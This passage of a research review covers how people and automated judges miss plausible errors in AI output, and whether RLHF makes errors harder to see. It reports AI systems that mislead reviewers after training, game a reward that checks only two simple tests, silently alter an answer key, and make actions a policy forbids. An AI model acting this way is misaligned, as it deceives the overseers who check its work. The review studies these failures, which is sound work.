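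Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Repairing the code must account for part of the difference. They also spent 62 per cent of their time not typing on the successful tasks, compared with 43 per cent on the others, which fits the idea that they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful tasks from failed ones.

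In the second round, participants ran extra checks no more often than in the first, but they chose them better and understood the results better. When they had evidence that could expose the defect, they recognized the defect in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After learning of an unexpected failure, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Programmers at work rarely get such a warning. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect. If such defects are rarer in real work, the low-prevalence effect suggests that programmers would catch a smaller share of them. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason.

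### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check the agent's next work more carefully. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. They suggest that a single success may be enough to restore trust.

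The 11 tasks came from only six people, however. A third group provides a baseline: when the silent defect came before the visible one in the same round, participants fixed it in 39 per cent of tasks. The 50 per cent after a visible failure is not far above that, so most of the contrast comes from the very low figure for those six people. The baseline is also imperfect, because everyone met the three types of task in the same order in both rounds, and by the second round all participants had already seen a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and a larger experiment could easily overturn it.

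### Judging short statements about code

Some researchers hope to make review easier by giving programmers less to read. A model writes an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't, and the programmer reviews the assertion instead of the whole program. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, could judge such assertions. Each programmer judged ten, about half of them wrong, and was shown the function's description and code alongside each one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, including the wrong ones.

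The programmers recognized 49 per cent of the wrong assertions and 74 per cent of the correct ones, so their false alarm rate was 26 per cent. Under the simple signal detection model, their discriminability was about 0.6, close to the 0.5 assumed for plausible substitutions in the earlier invented example. They were about equally confident in all their judgments, roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Unlike in the study of coding agents, neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

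Results varied widely between functions. One function returns the distinct numbers that two lists have in common. The wrong assertion kept duplicates, so it gave 1, 1 instead of 1 as the answer for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it recognized the error, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. This error is hidden, but it is a missing step rather than a substitution. For another function, 82 per cent rejected the wrong assertion, but 82 per cent also rejected the correct one, so the high rejection rate is not evidence that programmers recognized the error.

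Reviewers did well on a function that checks three conditions, one of which is that all its inputs are whole numbers. They recognized the correct assertion 82 per cent of the time and the wrong one, which left out the whole-number condition, 75 per cent of the time. Omissions are usually hard to find, as Panko's spreadsheet inspectors showed, but here reviewers could check each condition in the description against the assertion.

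To see how people reached their judgments, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Only 11 of the 50 judgments were wrong, and 7 of those 11 relied at least partly on intuition. When the programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample. Thinking aloud may partly explain the low error rate, because a person who has to explain each step probably works more carefully than one who clicks through a survey.

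Some of the assertions in the main experiment came with a plain-English explanation. On the whole, these explanations did not improve accuracy. The most harmful ones left out part of what the assertion required. With these incomplete explanations, programmers judged 54 per cent of the assertions correctly, compared with 63 per cent when there was no explanation, yet they felt more confident. That difference in accuracy is only suggestive, but programmers were reliably less accurate with incomplete explanations than with exact ones.

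### Experts and planted scores

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came closer to testing plausible substitutions alone, because each planted error replaced one score with another on the same five-point scale. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 teaching videos by themselves on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an LLM judge's scores and reasons, but the researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points. The experts marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with each score and could revise their own ratings. The researchers told them that the judge could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors. After the researchers removed doubtful cases, 26 planted errors remained.

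If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the scores that were about right. The programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues caught a slightly higher share of errors, but they flagged correct items more than twice as often. The experts' discriminability was about 1.1, nearly double that of the programmers. The tasks were too different for this to show that teachers are better reviewers than programmers.

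The experts caught more of the larger errors. Their catch rate was 29 per cent when the planted score was two points away from the judge's original score, 41 per cent when it was three points away and 55 per cent when it was four. The Moses illusion similarly weakens as the wrong name becomes less like the right one. Even the two-point errors, which were the hardest to catch, covered half the scale. Dong and colleagues did not test one-point errors, which are more plausible still. The experts also caught undeserved praise more often (51 per cent) than undeserved criticism (40 per cent).

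Experts seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 per cent after seeing a planted error and 17 per cent after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without acting on it. But a wrong score from the judge gives an expert no reason to change a sound rating. Only 17 per cent of the ratings revised after a planted error moved towards the false score, or about 11 of the 312 ratings that were followed by a planted error. The planted errors therefore did little damage, at least among people who had formed their own opinion first, but most users of AI output read the answer before they have an opinion.

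All 12 experts also missed a plausible substitution in one of the videos. The narrator said that DNA is copied during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division called meiosis, but it is copied before division begins. One expert said they did not know enough biology to judge. The LLM judge flagged the error, an early sign that AI might help reviewers.

The study was small, and one researcher set the reference scores after reading the judge's comments. But the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed when Dong and colleagues instead derived the reference scores from the experts' own first ratings.

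### Readers who repair the answer

These experiments count the errors that reviewers missed but reveal little about what the reviewers made of them. *Plausibility as Failure* offers an interpretation. One of its six researchers collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, three evaluated them without knowing which chatbot had written which, and two analysed the evaluations. The researchers asked about news events in the first round, everyday problems in the second and, as a trap, things that don't exist in the third.

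For one of the traps, the team asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that no such charter exists, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when the references were irrelevant. They also disagreed with one another. For the relevance of one answer about a train journey, one evaluator gave the lowest score because the answer contained no timetable, another gave a middling score, and the third gave the highest without comment.

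The researchers' central idea is that readers repair flawed answers. When a text is fluent and well organized, readers fill its gaps, smooth over its contradictions and treat its speculation as reasonable elaboration, so both the model and the reader contribute to a missed error. This resembles Gibson's account of reading, in which people infer what a writer probably meant. However, a reader who takes "Moses" for "Noah" has the right name in memory, while nobody could restore the true contents of a charter that does not exist. An evaluator may simply have found the listed changes useful and not minded that they didn't answer the question.

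The analysts inferred repair largely from what the evaluators left out of their comments, but an evaluator who says nothing may have repaired the error, tolerated it or never noticed it. The study also has only three evaluators and no catch rates. The idea that evaluators repair errors is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by asking readers to restate an answer in their own words and checking whether the error has disappeared.

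### Invented references in published papers

False references in accepted papers show what reviewers miss outside experiments. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after at least three reviewers read each one. They listed 100 false references in about 1 per cent of the papers (their page gives the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53). GPTZero sells the software they used, and Fortune (2026) reported that after an earlier scan, ICLR, another major AI conference, hired the company to check submissions.

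Independent counts confirm the problem but differ on its size. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. It counted only works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all the papers from three language technology conferences and found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.3 to 2.6 per cent. The researchers regard these counts as minimums.

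The organizers of one of these conferences, ACL, reported a similar problem in 2026. During final checks, they found references to non-existent publications in more than 100 papers that had already passed peer review, and withdrew the papers' acceptance. Software flagged the references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed each one. Reviewers had caught many other false references earlier, but ACL gives no figure for calculating what share they caught.

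Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 examples of false references at NeurIPS and classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as a mixture of real and false details. Another 4 had a working identifier that led to a different paper. The mixed group includes plausible substitutions. One reference combined the title of a real paper on predicting clicks with the authors, year and conference of another real paper, so a quick search for either paper would seem to confirm it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, describes a similar reference with a real title and the right conference but four wrong authors.

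Ansari argues that reviewers miss such references because the real details make them look trustworthy. That may be true of some, but nobody observed the reviewers, and a simpler explanation may be that many of them hardly look at the references. At least seven of the 100 references had visible signs of error. Two named the author as "Firstname Lastname", two credited John Smith and Jane Doe or a near variant, and three had identifiers ending in "XXXX". A reviewer who read the list with any care would have noticed these. If many reviewers hardly look, a plausible error is not much more likely to be missed than an obvious one.

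Sakai and colleagues explain why. A typical paper in their collection has 39 references, and two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious ones. Reviewers also work under time pressure and often outside their own specialty. In a survey of 94 researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 42 per cent said they copied formatted references without checking them, and 44 per cent chose responses that amounted to doing nothing when they came across a suspicious reference. Some false references may therefore remain in a paper even after a reviewer has noticed them, like the errors that Panko's spreadsheet teams ignored despite a warning.

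### False citations in court

In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check every citation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about false material produced by AI, mostly invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a vendor that took the figures from Charlotin's page. Charlotin, too, has a commercial interest, because he has developed reference-checking software.

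The people who filed the documents missed these errors, and someone later caught them. The list therefore can't show how many false citations nobody noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the list also leaves out fake citations that did not come from AI. Its rapid growth could reflect more errors, more careful checking or both.

The list probably over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, says its categories include invented cases, false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases and cases that were later overturned. A quick search exposes only the invented cases, so plausible substitutions are more likely to go unnoticed. Specialist software doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17 to 33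 per cent of answers from leading AI tools for legal research.

Opposing lawyers who check citations can be effective at catching false ones. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes the American case *Couvrette*, in which the defendants repeatedly pointed out false authorities in the plaintiffs' filings and then asked for sanctions. The defendants' lawyers had advantages that few other reviewers share, including databases for looking up each case and a client who stood to gain from every error they found.

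Researchers who expect errors can also catch them in their own work. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of AI errors, reports that during the research AI tools invented a quotation, made up a summary of a code review and silently altered an answer key. Manual checks caught all three errors before publication. The altered answer key is the closest to a plausible substitution, and it could have distorted every result that depended on it. Any errors that the checks missed would not appear in this list.

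## How well automated checkers find plausible errors

Manual checking is slow, so developers and publishers increasingly leave part of it to software. The simplest automated checkers count words or look for hedging, and the most elaborate are language models that take several minutes to check a single scientific paper. Features of the wording are almost useless for finding plausible errors, while LLM judges have caught anywhere from none to 99 per cent of the errors in a given test.

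### What the wording of an answer reveals

Some language models run on the user's phone or laptop, usually with no server to check what they produce. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the version of Apple's on-device model, with about 3 billion parameters, that outside developers can build into their apps. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 user-visible features of each answer, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to predict from these features whether an answer was right.

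The classifier had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. A more flexible classifier reached 0.57. On three other small models, the same test gave AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.64. Stated confidence did not help, because it averaged almost 99 out of 100 and was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

These results support the idea that hidden errors give readers few surface cues, at least in short answers from small models. Nearly three-quarters of the model's confident answers were wrong, so it is much weaker than the leading chatbots, and longer answers may contain more cues. An answer to a factual question counted as right only if it matched the stored answer almost exactly, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong for their wording, which would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The 15 features mainly describe how an answer is written. No people took part in the test,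 and a reader who knew the subject might still have noticed some of the errors.

### Asking the same question five times

Consistency sampling means asking a model the same question several times and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. Pandey and colleagues compared consistency sampling with five answers to signals that a program can read from a single answer. The table gives the AUROC of each signal on trivia questions and math word problems.

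| Signal | Trivia | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Balance of hedging and checking in the written reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Length was moderately informative on the word problems, perhaps because it reflected how hard a problem was. Only agreement among the answers worked on both kinds of question, and it requires generating five answers instead of one.

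An AUROC of 0.75 still leaves many false alarms. Pandey and colleagues also used consistency sampling as a filter, so that the model declined to answer whenever its five attempts disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the model without the filter gave 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the filter, it gave 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declined the other 74 questions. By the measures used for human reviewers, the filter had a catch rate of about 92 per cent and a false alarm rate of about 45 per cent.

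The filter seemed to do even better on questions with a false premise, such as those about things that don't exist, cutting the share that the model answered confidently from 75 to 3 per cent. But all of these questions were unanswerable, so a program that declined everything would have had a perfect score.

Consistency sampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives 1985 as the year of the Chernobyl disaster with a probability of 0.95, all five sampled answers will be 1985 in 77 per cent of cases (0.95⁵). Errors that come from a strong association, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, seem especially likely to recur. The method can also flag answers that are usually right. A model that names the right city with a probability of 0.55 will name it five times in a row only 5 per cent of the time, so a filter that required full agreement would reject nearly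 all of its right answers.

### Judges with an answer key

An LLM judge can assess what an answer says as well as how it is written. This is easiest when the judge also receives the correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 judges this way on four sets of questions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a full-sentence reply, and had to decide whether the reply was correct according to the reference. In one version of the test, half of the replies contained a plausible substitution, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann in place of Gianluigi Buffon.

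GPT-5 judged at least 99.4 per cent of these replies correctly on every set of questions, and the older GPT-4o at least 96.9 per cent. Even if all of their errors were missed substitutions, GPT-5 caught at least 98 per cent of the substitutions and GPT-4o at least 93 per cent. The researchers kept only substitutes that all 13 judges had already identified as wrong, which made the test easier.

The researchers were more interested in cases where the reference itself is wrong. They replaced "Buffon" in the reference with another name, so that a judge following its instructions should reject Buffon and accept the new name. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the set of questions, when the new name was a random one of the same type, and by 8 to 22 points when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. Judges did worst on replies that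 matched the wrong reference, often rejecting them despite the match.

The judges evidently relied on what they had learned in training. The fall in accuracy almost disappeared when the new reference was the answer the judge would have given, and it was larger when the new name was famous than when it was obscure. Firmer instructions to follow the reference helped GPT-4o only partly, reducing the fall from 49 to 34 points on science questions with random references. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased that fall to 66 points, but reduced the fall for plausible references.

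Whether a judge should follow the answer key depends on which of them is right. If a country has elected a new president since the judge's training ended, a judge that relies on what it learned in training will mark the current name as wrong. But if the key contains an error, the judge should overrule it, as a reviewer would. GPT-4o overruled plausible errors in the key much less often than random ones, and GPT-5 would have followed almost any faulty key. The judges could only call a reply correct or incorrect, so they had no way to report that the key looked wrong.

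### Marks for a faulty project

Judges often have to work without an answer key. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write and grade complete projects, each with code, a dataset and a short paper. To test the grading, Alexander made seven copies of one finished project that used earthquake data and planted one fault in each. Every model graded the original and each copy three times against 26 criteria. The models received the project's files and a record of whether the code had run.

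| Version of the project | Average mark from seven graders | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 92% | 82% |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Adjustment for latitude missing from the code | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| Wrong main result | 92% | 87% | 82% |
| Tests that check nothing | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| Wrong data source named | 93% | 90% | 83% |
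| Association presented as a causal effect | 93% | 86% | 85% |
| Broken reference to a table | 95% | 93% | 84% |

Only the invented data had a large effect on the average, because the grading instructions required a zero for any project that used simulated data in its main paper. Six of the graders gave the zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all eight versions 100 per cent.

The wrong data source is a clear example of a plausible substitution. The paper named the International Seismological Centre, but the code downloaded its data from the US Geological Survey. This fault lowered the mark by 2 points on average, and the wrong main result lowered it by 3. When the same grader marked the same project repeatedly, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average, so a single mark could not have shown that anything was wrong. The graders deducted more for the missing adjustment, which the paper described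 but the code left out. GPT-6 Sol deducted 15 points and its smaller relative GPT-6 Luna 11, so these two probably detected the mismatch between paper and code.

Marks measure detection only roughly, because a grader might flag the wrong data source in its comments and still deduct only one of the 108 points. Alexander compared marks rather than comments, and used only one project. Still, anyone who accepted work based on its average mark would have accepted six of the seven faulty copies.

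### Agents that take the wrong action

An AI agent can also make a plausible error through its actions, for example by moving the right customer to the wrong flight. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a test in which agents can change the database of an airline or a shop and must follow a written policy. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and an LLM judge passed it.

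Im compared several ways of checking these conversations. One was a rule with no language model, which recorded only whether the agent had changed the database and whether the task called for a change. Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. They found that the agent had handled the change wrongly in 53, and in 11 of those it had made a change that the policy forbade.

The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes but only 24 of the 53 errors overall. In 25 of the 29 errors it missed, the agent made a change the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. These errors are the closest to plausible substitutions, and the rule can't detect them because the agent took the right kind of action.

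The LLM judges received the full transcript, with or without the policy. The last column covers the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct.

| Checker | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 11 |
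| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 2 |

The weaker judges passed nearly everything, and asking them again would not have exposed their errors. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict both times in 98 per cent of conversations, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56 per cent.

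With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 51 of the 53 errors but also failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. Without the policy, it caught 34 errors and failed 11 correct conversations. Under the simple signal detection model, its discriminability was about 1.2 in both cases, so the policy lowered its threshold for failing a conversation but did not improve its ability to tell good conversations from bad ones. The teachers who checked an LLM judge's scores in *EduPanel* had a similar discriminability, about 1.1, on a very different task.

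GPT-5.6 Sol caught some of the errors that the simple rule could not. Without the policy, it caught 34 errors, 29 of which were not forbidden changes. There were 42 errors of this kind, and 25 of them had wrong content or timing. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol caught all of the other 17, it must have caught at least 12 of those 25.

These numbers come from a small sample. The two annotators worked at the same organization and initially disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations. The rule also had an advantage over the judges, because someone had specified in advance whether each task called for a change. Im cites Advani (2026), a larger study of the same benchmark in which judges separated failed from successful conversations with an AUROC of at most 0.65.

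### Planted errors in scientific papers

Scientific papers are a harder test, because an error may be buried in dozens of pages. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two language models plant errors in papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial errors. They gave the resulting 713 test cases to five models and asked each to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error.

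GPT 5 did best, but its top three passages included the planted error in only 19.2 per cent of cases, and its top ten in 39.1 per cent. The other four models found between 20 and 35 per cent of the errors in their top ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, although it had planted nearly two-thirds of the errors.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark of errors in studies that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, from about 18 months earlier, caught around 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught about 83 per cent, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99 per cent in papers with a single error. The price of catching half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

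The most direct comparison with human experts comes from medicine. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California asked 15 language models to review clinical trial papers with planted errors of method, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients to treatments. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report on the study, the models caught 53 to 96 per cent of the errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Human reviewers had caught 27 per cent.

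The human figure comes from a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers without knowing they contained planted errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what is probably the same experiment. On average, reviewers found three of nine significant errors, and nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none.

The models could have had an unfair advantage if the 2008 papers, or articles about them, were in their training text. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article in the Russian magazine N + 1, that the researchers therefore added a second set of papers, randomized trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 caught 99 per cent of the errors in the newer papers, so familiarity with the old ones can't explain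 its success.

Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was close behind with 94 per cent, which suggests that the scorers did not strongly favour a model from their own company. The human side of the comparison is less certain, because the experiment is 18 years old and reviewers might find more errors if they knew that a paper contained some.

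Only a year earlier, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on the related task of checking papers against CONSORT, a checklist of what the report of a randomized trial should contain. The models were good at recognizing properly reported items, but they could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in method.

### AI as a peer reviewer

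AI has also recently overtaken well-paid experts at peer review, which involves more than finding errors. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays academics to review others' work before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and once with customized instructions and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

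The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews. This is good evidence that using AI reviewers need not increase false alarms. But the drafts contained no planted errors, so the study could not measure what share of errors the reviewers caught. The service also asks its reviewers for constructive suggestions rather than a search for one fatal flaw. King and Worthington mention an earlier comparison of reviews for 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

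Mathematicians have an advantage in checking AI reviews, because a counterexample can prove that a theorem is false as stated. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and his colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent papers. The first batch contained 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026. According to the model, about 6 per cent of them had major errors and another 30 per cent had minor ones that were simple to repair.

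The study found major errors in only 2 of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5 per cent). At the earlier rate, it would have found about 8. Gehrunger thinks that many authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. He also suggests that newer papers contain more AI-generated arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. If so, the remaining errors would be the ones that AI checkers tend to miss. The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contained.

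### Why the results differ

Newer models probably account for much of the gap in catch rates between *FLAWS* and the 2026 results. The two sets of tests used different papers and errors, so their rates are not directly comparable. But in Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's work, the catch rate rose from 30 to 99 per cent on a single benchmark.

Opus 5.5, which caught 96 per cent of the errors in the clinical papers, was also one of Alexander's graders. There it gave the project with the wrong data source 83 per cent, one point more than it gave the original, so a better model doesn't explain the difference between the two results. The task may explain part of it, because a model that fills in a marking scheme has to judge many qualities at once. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review,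 but did better when asked specifically to look for errors.

Detection also depends on the type of error. A trial that assigns patients to treatments by a flawed procedure violates a well-known standard, so a model can recognize the flaw from the paper and its general knowledge. But a plausible substitution may not conflict with anything in the document. If a paper reports 214 patients instead of 241 and uses the wrong number throughout, a checker can find the error only by consulting the trial's records. The high catch rates for errors of method are therefore poor evidence of how often the same models would catch a wrong name or number.

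For such errors, access to the right information may matter more than the strength of the model. Even GPT-4o caught nearly all the substituted names when it had the correct answer to compare them with. Alexander's graders, by contrast, could compare the named data source with the code, but they never saw the finished paper as a reader would, and the correct main result may not have been in their files. The information also has to settle the specific point in question. The airline and shop policies contained the relevant rules, but a judge still had to work out how they applied to each conversation, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy mainly made it stricter. A judge without outside information may share the writer's false belief and so miss the error.

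Some high catch rates come with many false alarms. In *FLAWS*, a reader who followed up all ten of GPT 5's suggestions for every paper would have checked about 26 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may have contained real errors that the conference's reviewers had missed. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott examined how many reported errors were real, but they used the older Codex 5.5, so we have no false alarm figure to compare with Codex 5.6 Sol's 99 per cent catch rate.

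## Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give answers that human raters approve. Raters approve some wrong answers because they don't notice the error. Training should therefore remove the errors that raters notice before the ones they miss, and it might even favour the ones they miss.

The argument supports a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that training removes visible errors, so hidden errors make up a larger share of those that remain. The strong claim is that the model also gets better at making wrong answers convincing, so a reviewer becomes more likely to accept the same wrong answer.

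### A worked example

Suppose that 50 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 30 per cent are visibly wrong and 20 per cent contain a hidden error. Raters approve 90 per cent of the correct answers, 10 per cent of the visibly wrong ones and 80 per cent of those with a hidden error. One round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 per cent. These numbers are invented.

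After one round, 70 per cent of the answers are correct, 5 per cent are visibly wrong and 25 per cent contain a hidden error. The model makes fewer errors overall, but the raters' catch rate has halved, from 62 to 31 per cent. The raters are as careful as before, and no single error has become more convincing, so reviewers can look much worse even if only the weak claim is true. Hidden errors also make up a larger share of all answers than before, because they have replaced some of the visible errors.

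The effect of further training depends on whether raters approve correct answers more often than answers with hidden errors. The last two columns of the table give the share of all answers that contain a hidden error. This share starts at 20 per cent.

| Correct answers approved | Hidden errors approved | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 25% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 27% | 29% |
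| 80% | 90% | 30% | 57% |

If raters even slightly prefer correct answers to answers with hidden errors, enough training makes hidden errors rarer. If raters can't tell the two apart, training removes only the visible errors. Training replaces correct answers with wrong ones only if raters prefer the wrong ones.

RLHF has no such rounds, but it penalizes the model for moving too far from the original. With reward r and penalty strength β, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, β = 1 gives the same result as one round, and β = 0.1 gives the same result as ten.

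The example keeps the approval rates fixed. According to the strong claim, they change during training because the model learns to present wrong answers in ways that raters approve more often.

### What raters approve

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that raters may rate a convincing wrong answer highly and may mark down a correct answer that they can't follow. Both errors move a model towards the bottom row of the table. Sometimes raters never see the step that went wrong. For example, if an assistant installs software in the background and reports success, the rater judges only the report.

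Training can also produce visible errors. A reward model assigns a score to any string of tokens, including nonsense, and a model trained too hard against it may learn to produce nonsense that scores well. *Deep Learning for Physicists* gives this as the reason for the penalty. The argument about hidden errors therefore applies to training that stays where the reward model imitates people reasonably well.

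*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over an accurate one that hedges, because the confident answer seems more complete. If so, training could create plausible substitutions without changing any fact. For example, a model could learn to shorten "Exploded in 1985, I think, but check the year" to "Exploded in 1985", which keeps the wrong year but removes the warning. Benchmarks that reward guessing also favor confident answers over hedged ones.

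*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace. This shows that approval and misleading language can rise together, although these kinds of language are mostly not substitutions, since a vague or misleading sentence may contain no wrong item.

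### Testing the strong claim on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training. They distinguished three kinds of reward. The true reward depends on whether the answer is correct, which may take experts with unlimited time to establish. The human reward is one person's verdict under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that verdict, used because paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much. They suspected that a model trained on the substitute would learn to exploit weaknesses in real people's judgment as well as in the substitute.

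In the question-answering task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage, chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments and another that imitated the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.

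In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult problems. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, but a program earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude rule predicted people's verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49.

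Thirty-five people hired online, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to questions about passages. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. All the reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the reviewers knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

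| | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from evaluated arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

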